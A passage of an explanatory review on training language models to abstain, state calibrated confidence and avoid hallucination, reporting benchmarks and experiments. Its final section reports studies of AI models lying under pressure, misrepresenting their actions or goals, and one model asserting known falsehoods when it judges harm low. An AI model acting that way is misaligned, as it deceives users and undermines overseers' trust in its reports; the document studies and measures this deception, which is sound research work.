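At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

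### Whether models follow the stated rule

A model might abstain more because the prompt mentions abstaining, regardless of the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four small open models, each at three stages of training. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

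The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more often.

The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In a further test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly), they averaged 0.037.

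The four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon reports that it still abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%. These results suggest that large models follow such rules loosely and small ones hardly at all.

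Zong and colleagues had more success when they used one prompt to ask the model for a confidence score, give it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and tell it that it would score 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. By the formula above, the model should answer only when p exceeds 0.7.

To find out whether the abstentions were well placed, they made the model guess after each one. They then calculated

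J = (share of wrong answers withheld) + (share of right answers given) − 1.

J is 1 if the model withholds exactly the answers that would have been wrong, and about 0 if it abstains at random. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA.

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers given | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.04 |
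| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.35 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.48 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.44 |

Telling the model to say "I don't know" produced the fewest errors among the answers it gave, but suppressed more than half of the answers that would have been right. I-CALM kept most of those, though a simple cut-off on the model's stated confidence did slightly better, except with GPT-5 mini. Averaged over three models, I-CALM's J was 28.7% higher than the best alternative that answered equally often.

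Even so, GPT-5 mini did not follow the announced rule. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers should have been wrong, but 35.5% were. Zong and colleagues removed one element at a time and found that the credit for abstaining had the strongest effect. Moon suggests that models may respond more to whether abstaining earns any credit than to how much it earns.

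Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, one of the open models, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 50%. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but at 75% it still did no better than a model that always abstained. The same method with two thresholds did beat constant abstention at 75% on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a single run. These experiments cover one fine-tuning method on small models and don't show that a larger training run would fail.

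### Training rewards that favour guessing or silence

When developers train reasoning with reinforcement learning, they commonly reward only a correct final answer, so declining to answer earns no reward. Such training may affect behavior well beyond the training tasks. Ravikumar cites a study by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools.

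Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), on which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models. According to Moon, AbstentionBench also tests unanswerable questions, so it is weaker evidence about whether models withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. The scoring rule would predict a drop in abstention, since it gives no credit for declining and so favors attempting an answer.

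The binary retrieval-augmented reward has the opposite problem. With its values of a = 1 and k = 0, the formula gives a threshold of p > 1, which no answer can meet. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the model from always abstaining.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the model chooses only between abstaining and an answer with probability p of earning the reward, and the drift penalty has weight β. If training runs until it can improve the total no further, then

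odds of abstaining = original odds × e^((1 − p)/β).

If a model originally abstained 1% of the time, setting β to 0.1 would make it abstain 2.7% of the time when p is 0.9, 60% when p is 0.5 and 97% when p is 0.2. This is sensible, because the model abstains mostly where it is likely to be wrong. With β at 0.001, however, it would almost always abstain, even when p is 0.9.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a weight of 0.001 in their main run with Qwen3-8B, which still answered nearly half of the PopQA questions. Their training probably ended well before this extreme, partly because they had a rule to stop if general test scores fell too far. Such a reward can work, but how readily the model abstains then depends on β and on when training stops. With a penalty for errors and no credit for abstaining, the threshold stays at k/(1 + k) whatever β is, and the developer can choose it directly. However,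 a penalty does not guarantee stable training. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with an option to abstain could produce a model that always abstained.

### What the scoring rule cannot supply

All these formulas assume that the scorer knows which answers were wrong. On SimpleQA it does, because the benchmark comes with an answer key. For open-ended claims, a developer might use a checker that searches the web and count every unsupported answer as an error. As before, let r be the chance that the checker finds support for a true claim and f the chance that it finds support for a false one. If the scoring rule is meant to set a threshold of t, training will actually favour answering only when

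p > (t − f)/(r − f),

provided that r is greater than f. The table shows what this does to an intended threshold of 75%.

| Support found for true claims (r) | Support found for false claims (f) | Threshold that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 90% | 2% | 83% |
| 95% | 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 2% | Above 100%, so always abstain |

In the last row, a model would do best to abstain even on facts it knew for certain, because the checker would mark too many of its true answers as wrong. This would happen with claims that rest on unpublished records or blocked news sites. Planted pages instead raise f, so the model learns to answer when it is less sure than the developer intended.

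Answer keys contain mistakes too. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that rightly rejects an official answer loses a point.

The theory of one-off facts doesn't help to find the errors either. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version, a fact is any statement that the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The later versions start from a given set of errors and do not specify how to identify them.

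However, a developer may not need many labels. Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. OLMo 3 gave its best answer and estimated how likely it was to be right. Moon used labelled questions to correct these estimates, and a program released only the answers whose corrected estimate exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, where always abstaining scores 0, the method scored −0.042 with 100 labels, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred labels, which people could check by hand.

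Those labels have to come from similar questions. When Moon corrected the estimates on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied them to PopQA, the method did worse than always abstaining at the 75% threshold. When the estimates were corrected on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the method was only too cautious. A developer would therefore need fresh outside labels whenever users start asking about something new.

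### Labels made by removing evidence

For questions about a supplied document, training can produce its own abstention labels. Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* describes a method from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, based on a type of mathematical proof in which one party tries to convince another. Two procedures, Merlin and Morgana, edit the document before the model in training, called Arthur, receives it.

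1. A program hides one sentence at a time and records how much this lowers Arthur's probability of giving the correct answer.
2. Merlin keeps the sentences that matter most and hides the least useful ones.
3. Morgana hides the sentences that matter most and keeps the rest, so the document still looks relevant.
4. Arthur answers from the original document and from both edited versions, without any sign of which is which.
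5. Training rewards a correct answer on the original and on Merlin's version, and an abstention on Morgana's.

Suppose a contract requires a buyer to report a defect in writing within ten working days, and the buyer sends a signed letter after fifteen. A model that can see the deadline should answer that the notice came too late. Morgana hides the deadline but leaves the rule about writing, which the letter satisfies. A model that relies on whatever rule it can find will wrongly accept the notice.

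The method needs questions with known answers, but nobody has to mark which ones are unanswerable. The program repeats its ranking as Arthur changes, so the edits always target the evidence Arthur currently relies on. A label can still be wrong if Morgana hides too little and the answer remains in the document, in which case training penalises Arthur for finding it.

On five sets of questions, Arthur gave 18 to 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers from insufficient documents than the same models did after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the original documents stayed the same. The test also measures how far an answer depends on the document. If Arthur's combined error rate on the two edited versions is ε, at least

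1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information came from the document, out of a possible 1. An error rate of 5% gives 0.71. On most of the test sets the trained models reached 0.55 to 0.6, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 8% to 9.5%.

Aleph Alpha also tested a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 legal questions about a planned hydrogen pipeline. The case file left 22 of them undecided. The model identified 20 of these as undecided, compared with 11 for the same model without the special training. Three frontier models identified 16 each, and Claude Opus 5 identified 6. The difference between 20 and 11 is substantial, but that between 20 and 16 could easily be chance, since each system answered each question once.

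The trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts in all, against 15 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, which implies that the trained model declined to decide at least ten questions that the file did answer. The developer sets the balance between wrong verdicts and unnecessary abstentions by choosing how heavily to weight Morgana's documents in training, and the method includes no guidance on where to set it.

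The game teaches a model to recognise missing context, so it uses no live source. It gives no label for a birthday the model recalls without a document, so it can't teach the model which memories to trust. It also treats the document as true. If the document were the invented web page claiming that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, training would reward the answer "red" as long as that sentence was present.

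## Calibration: training a model to state the right confidence

A model that can only answer or abstain can't express how sure it is. Someone deciding whether to take two medicines together would want to know whether the model is 60% or 99% sure that the combination is safe. If the model is calibrated, 60% of the claims it makes with 60% confidence are true, as are 99% of those it makes with 99% confidence.

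The table shows an invented model's record on 1,000 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 90% | 500 | 375 | 75% |

This model is overconfident at every level. Expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the claims:

0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 percentage points, usually written as 0.115.

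A calibrated model can still be uninformative. Of the 1,000 claims, 645 are true. If the model stated 64.5% confidence in every claim, its calibration error would be zero, but readers couldn't use that number to decide which claims to trust. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that guesses twice at a question, gets it right once, and gives both guesses 50% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader choose between the two guesses.

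Researchers therefore also measure how often a model gives a true claim higher confidence than a false one, counting ties as half. This figure, the AUC, is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to truth and 1 when every true claim gets higher confidence than every false one.

### Why the Brier score favours honest probabilities

The Brier score is the squared gap between stated confidence q and the result y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. If a claim has probability p of being true, the expected score is

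p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model controls only q, and the expression is lowest when q equals p. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and y, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p). For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, this falls as q rises, so the model would minimize its expected penalty by saying 100%.

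The term p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, so a model can also improve its score by separating likely claims from unlikely ones. The invented model in the table scores 0.230. It would score almost the same, 0.229, if it said 64.5% every time. If it kept its three groups but stated the true share for each, it would score 0.215. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 regardless of which claims are true, which makes 0.25 a useful benchmark.

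Wu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, derive a Brier-type reward from the abstention threshold. Imagine a program that shows an answer only if the model's confidence q is at least t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and a withheld one 2t − 1, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when p exceeds t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

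This equals one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. The expected reward is highest when q equals p. That maximum is p², so the model also earns more reward by being right more often.

### Training with a checker that makes mistakes

A proper scoring rule makes a model's confidence match its labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose a checker marks a tenth of true claims as false and a tenth of false claims as true. If a model is right 90% of the time, the checker will mark its claims as true at a rate of

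0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Training will therefore teach the model to say 82%. In general, if the checker finds support for a share r of true claims and a share f of false ones, and training counts every unsupported claim as false, the model learns to say

q = f + (r − f)p.

| Actual chance of being true | r = 90%, f = 10% | r = 70%, f = 2% | r = 10%, f = 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 69% | 10% |
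| 90% | 82% | 63% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 16% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 20% |

The middle column gives results for a checker that cannot find support for many true claims. The last column uses the earlier example of obscure topics with planted pages, where training would make the model more confident in claims that are less likely to be true.

More training data would not help, because random labelling errors change the probability that the reward trains the model to state. A larger training run would only make the model give the shifted figure of 82% more consistently. These errors matter less when a reward only has to rank answers, since they shrink the differences between answers but usually leave the order intact.

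A developer who knows r and f can reverse the effect by calculating (q − f)/(r − f), which turns 82% back into 90%. But r and f vary across topics, so people would have to check a sample of claims on each topic.

### Claims that never receive a label

Calibration also depends on which claims the checker can judge. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, each with 90% confidence. The checker reaches a verdict on 700 of them, and 90% of those are true. Only 60% of the other 300 are true, perhaps because they concern obscure people. The model looks perfectly calibrated on the 700 judged claims, but only 81% of all its claims are true.

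The labels alone cannot show this. In the Baidu experiment by Li and colleagues, the checker left about 17% of claims undecided and supported 95.4% of the rest. Even if all its verdicts were right, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 79% to 96%. To narrow that range, people would have to check a random sample of the undecided claims in other ways, such as phoning the organisation concerned.

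### Waiting to see what happens

Future events can supply labels without anyone weighing conflicting pages. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing by 30 June, the parliament's records will show on 1 July whether it passed. That label could not have been in any dataset that existed when the model made the forecast.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. For each question, the team picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. A second run added about 100,000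 machine-generated questions.

The main danger in such experiments is that the answer leaks into the question. The team took three precautions with its 1,265 test questions:

- Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had been settled.
- The test included only questions that were originally due to close before the team built the dataset. Otherwise, a question such as "Will the minister resign this year?" would be in the data by March only if the minister had already resigned.
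- OpenAI's o3 model looked for headlines containing information from after the forecast date, and the team dropped the affected questions.

The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. Polymarket's prices did better on both measures, at 0.151 and 0.043.

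The experiment also showed that a training algorithm can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Standard group relative policy optimisation divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of the model's forecasts say 90% and half say 100%. The 100% forecasts score 0.01 better when the event happens and 0.19 worse when it doesn't, so 90% is the better forecast on average. The division makes both differences the same size, so training favours 100%, which scores better nine times out of ten.

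The model trained with this division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but the model sometimes produced gibberish, so the team added penalties for that. Such additions to the reward don't necessarily distort the forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, proves under its assumptions that a separate reward for correct formatting leaves the best forecast unchanged.

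### Future-as-Label

The same group, at Lightning Rod Labs, then automated the whole process. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) took news articles published up to a chosen date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and recorded the outcomes without seeing any forecasts. The team discarded questions that Gemini could not settle with high confidence.

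The team trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of these questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model produced four forecasts for each question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. The team tested the model on later questions, including 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus.

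| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

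On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. On the generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19%. The trained model also beat one seven times its size. These gains are large, but the untrained model was hardly better than always predicting 50%, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

The team did not compare the model with other constant forecasts. If only 23% of the Metaculus questions had turned out "yes", always forecasting 23% would have scored about 0.18 without any knowledge of the individual questions.

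The test questions may also not have been entirely new to the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues state that the training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date. They tested their own Qwen3 models only on events from May 2025 onwards, after the weights were released in April. The Future-as-Label tests start earlier, in February. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that few answers, if any, had leaked.

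### Learning from tomorrow's news

Both of these experiments used events that had already happened. The outcomes were new to the model, but the researchers had them on file. FutureWorld runs the process in real time, as Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FutureWorld*:

1. Each day, the system collects possible events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 questions, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature. It keeps 500.
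2. At 20:00, the model searches the web at least once for each question and makes four separate forecasts, which the system stores.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and calculates a Brier reward for each stored forecast.
4. The training algorithm updates the weights, and the process starts again.

The answers cannot leak because nobody knows them yet. Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, and Brier scores and calibration errors fell.

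They compared the trained models only with the untrained versions and with GPT-5.4, so the experiment doesn't show that live training works better than training on a stored set of recent questions. Chandak and colleagues point out that a stored set loses its value because newer models will have been trained on text about the events. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of new outcomes, but they could collect them in batches every few months without connecting the training run to the web.

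FutureWorld also let its models read prediction markets, so they may have improved partly by learning to look up the odds. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Do Your Own Research*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions, letting it search the web as it trained. To keep out later information, they blocked prediction markets, filtered pages by date and had Claude Haiku judge every remaining result.

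Training cut the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, the lowest of any model in the comparison, but its Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The gap between this score and Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 is far too small to mean much, though Afifi and colleagues stress that their model did better. The questions were hard because the team had excluded any on which the market was nearly certain, but the crowd still scored 0.189. Showing the models the market price improved their scores by roughly 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of training.

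### Delay and the choice of questions

A forecast can't be labelled until its outcome is known, so forecasts about the next decade cannot supply labels for a model in training now. FutureWorld discarded the questions whose outcomes it could not find, an average of 35.65%, which left about 320 labelled questions a day. At that rate, it would take more than five months to match the roughly 52,000 training questions that Chandak and colleagues generated from old news articles.

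Missing outcomes may also bias the labels. If the question is whether a company will announce a merger tomorrow, a website will report an announcement at once, but no website may report that there wasn't one. Discarding questions with no reported outcome would then make mergers look more common than they are.

The choice of questions is just as uneven. Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that all the main forecasting platforms have too many questions about American politics and each has a speciality, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. In the training set that Afifi and colleagues used, 74% of the questions were about politics, cryptocurrency or finance. Chandak and colleagues drew on five general news outlets instead, but Reuters and the Associated Press had blocked the archive they used.

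Yes-or-no questions add another problem, because a model that reasons badly can often still guess right and be rewarded. Chandak and colleagues therefore asked for short answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, along with a probability. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse. Using only the Brier-type reward made the model explore fewer possible answers to hard questions, probably because the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer, so raising p from 5% to 10% gains less than 0.01. The team used the sum of the two rewards.

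Forecasts can cover only part of what assistants are asked, because some claims, such as that Vermeer died in 1675, have no future outcome to check. Training on forecasts could still help if good calibration carries over to other subjects, and Chandak and colleagues report that it did on several standard benchmarks. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a model trained on generated news questions had not yet been tested in expert tournaments or with real money.

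### From mathematics to factual questions

The most serious objection to the claim that calibration needs live sources is that a model could learn calibration from mathematics, where a program can check every answer. Wu and colleagues tested this directly.

They first gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a different threshold with each problem, but it largely ignored them, as Moon's small models did. They then had it state a confidence with each answer and trained it with the Brier-type reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, its calibration error fell from 0.632 to 0.177 and its AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.902. Ordinary training for correct answers lowered the calibration error only to 0.560 and raised the AUC only to 0.786.

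The team then gave the model the factual questions in SimpleQA without any further training.

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-4B, calibrated on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 |
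| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a transferable "meta-skill" that does not depend on factual knowledge. The rise in AUC supports this conclusion. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would not change the AUC, so the model must have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But the team did not report SimpleQA results for the model trained only for correct answers, so some of the gain might come from ordinary mathematics training.

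The confidence levels themselves transferred poorly. If the model was overconfident at every level, the figures imply that its average stated confidence fell from about 88% to 52%, but only 6% of its answers were right. Stating 6% confidence every time would have given a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.055. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, the trained model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, whereas always abstaining would have been correct on 94%.

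A plausible explanation is that the model learned a level of confidence suited to mathematics, where it was right far more often. That training provided no information about how rarely it answers obscure factual questions correctly. The same would apply to questions about facts that have changed since its training text ended.

However, correcting the general level of confidence is fairly easy. A few hundred factual questions with known answers might be enough, as they were when Moon corrected a model's estimates of its own accuracy. The model could then learn much of the ability to rank answers from training on mathematics, and a small outside sample could set the level. This weakens the case for checking every claim against live sources during training.

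### Confidence within long answers

A single probability is of little use for an answer with thirty claims, some certain and some doubtful. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, propose Calibration-Aware Generation, which trains a model to judge each step of its reasoning before it writes the answer. The team, from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, prepared the training data in four steps:

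1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web search results.
3. A program marks a step as reliable if the share of its claims with support reaches a set threshold, and as unreliable otherwise. Steps that contain nothing to check get a separate mark.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and removing or softening the rest.

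The model then learns to produce the marked reasoning followed by the cautious answer. All the searches happen before this training begins. In a second stage, smaller models learn from a larger model trained the same way.

The table shows results from the main training stage, averaged over five question sets. Completeness measures the number of supported claims against a target, with no extra credit for exceeding it.

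| Model | Claims with support, before | Claims with support, after | Completeness, before | Completeness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

Luo and colleagues also trained these models with the VeriScore and binary rewards, but this raised the share of supported claims much less. The original experiments had found large gains, so the result may depend on the training questions and settings. Biographies remained difficult even after training, with fewer than half of Qwen3-14B's claims about people supported.

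Both parts of the method, the rewritten answers and the reliability marks, seem to matter. Training on both raised Qwen3-14B's combined score for support and completeness from 67.5 to 73.1. The score reached 69.7 with the rewritten answers but no marks, and 68.0 with the marks but the original answers. The marks also affect the length of the model's answers, which grew when the team changed unreliable marks to reliable ones and shrank when it did the opposite.

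The completeness figures may miss some losses. Qwen3-14B's answers became about 61% shorter, but its completeness score barely changed, partly because supported claims beyond the target don't count toward it. The missing text probably included some padding and may have included useful detail.

The method is also further from calibration than its name suggests. The best thresholds were around 40% to 50%, so the model can learn to mark a step as reliable when half of the step's claims lack support. Luo and colleagues evaluated the marks only by AUC, which measures how well the model ranks its steps but not whether a stated probability would be right. The final answer includes no probabilities.

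## Deception: what a source check can and cannot detect

A model with perfectly calibrated internal estimates could still tell a user something it gives only a 2% chance of being true. A check against sources would probably show that the statement is false, but not whether the model lied or made a mistake. Training a model not to deceive requires a signal that distinguishes lies from mistakes.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

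*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. A speaker can also mislead with true statements by leaving out or playing down whatever would change the listener's mind.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. As a practical test, Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.

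Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that the manufacturer has not recalled a certain kettle. There are four possibilities.

| | There was no recall | There was a recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Model believes there was no recall** | Honest and correct | Honest error |
| **Model believes there was a recall** | Attempted lie that happens to be true | Lie |

A source check can detect whether a statement is true, but not whether the speaker believes it. It flags honest errors and lies alike, and it passes an attempted lie that happens to be true. It would also pass an assistant's reply that said only that a kettle had passed its safety tests in 2024, even if the manufacturer had recalled the kettle in 2025.

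How strongly a false statement suggests lying depends on how much the model knows. Suppose its beliefs on a yes-or-no question are right with probability a. A lie contradicts the belief, so it is false with probability a, while an honest statement is false with probability 1 − a. If the model lies in a share ℓ of its statements, the share of its false statements that are lies is

ℓa / (ℓa + (1 − ℓ)(1 − a)).

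Suppose 5% of a model's statements are lies, meaning that it asserts the opposite of what it believes. If its beliefs about a topic are right 60% of the time, 7% of its false statements on that topic are lies. That share rises to 32% if its beliefs are right 90% of the time, and to 84% if they are right 99% of the time. A false statement about a capital city is therefore much better evidence of lying than one about whether a minor composer ever visited Vienna, because the model is more likely to know the capital.

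A reward based on sources can discourage lying without identifying any lies. If a true statement receives a reward of 1 and a false one receives 0, a model whose beliefs are true with probability a will average a by stating them and 1 − a by contradicting them. Honesty therefore receives more reward whenever the model is right more than half the time. This is a good argument for source checks in training, but it applies only to claims that a checker can settle, and it doesn't reward the model for mentioning the recall.

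### Claims about the model itself

Assistants also make claims that no public page could confirm, such as "I ran the tests and they passed", "I suggested this hotel because it is the closest" or "I will delete the file afterwards". *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts deception into seven categories by what it misrepresents: facts about the world, the model's own beliefs and uncertainty, its reasoning, the sources of its information, its capabilities, its future commitments and its objectives. Public sources can settle most claims about the world and show whether a cited document exists, but they offer little help with the rest.

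Shi and colleagues then examined 50 existing benchmarks. All tested fabrication, but only 18% tested omission. Only three touched on technically true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, and none made these its main subject. Forty-two percent focused on claims about the world.

These figures probably overstate how well researchers have covered goal-directed deception. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically produces false beliefs as deception, including ordinary hallucination, and 58% of the benchmarks concern misleading output with no evidence of a goal behind it.

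Testing for omission requires a list of what the answer should have included, and testing for misleading emphasis requires a judgement about what a reader would infer. Shi and colleagues suggest adding parallel versions to existing factual tests. A test that checks whether the assistant's claims about the kettle are true could also check whether it mentioned the recall and whether a customer would conclude that the kettle was safe.

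### Testing statements against beliefs

MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built, identifies lies by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and each concerns a fact such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement.
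2. Neutral questions ask the model about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent.
3. A judge model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares them.

If the pressured statement differs from the belief, the example counts as a lie. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs do not.

In the original results from early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Human labels for 150 examples matched the automated results 86.4% of the time. When the team removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements, its admissions and denials matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested,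 but the results show that greater accuracy does not by itself make a model honest.

MASK uses the correct answer only to measure accuracy, not to decide whether a model lied, so it can detect a lie even when the model's belief about the fact is wrong. This counts against the argument that developers need live sources to test for deception.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) measures how much knowing the correct answer helps a detector, Jev, identify deception in replies from Google's Gemma 2 2B. On DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios in which a model has a reason to deceive, showing Jev the deceptive goal raised its AUC from 0.926 to 0.976. Adding the correct answer raised it by only another 0.003. Gemma 2 2B is very small, and a larger model might deceive more subtly.

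Known facts make it easier to build tests for deception. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. If the model then gave a wrong answer when told to lie, ignorance was an unlikely explanation. But a fixed list of trivia is enough for this, so the test doesn't need live web search.

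A model that searches is harder to test because what it reads can change its beliefs. Suppose a model's weights still give Keir Starmer as prime minister, but it has just read that Andy Burnham replaced him. If it then names Starmer, a belief test without search would wrongly mark the statement as honest. The evaluator therefore has to include the same pages when asking the neutral question. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of MASK's six types of pressure puts the relevant facts in the prompt, so it needs no separate belief question.

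### Honesty scores in 2026

Developers still use MASK, but published scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic report, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These scores may not be comparable, because reports can treat evasive replies differently. MASK's own honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, including those with evasive replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4% on this measure, but no leading model in the original results gave explicitly honest answers in more than 46% of cases.

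Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows system prompts to assert something it knows to be false.

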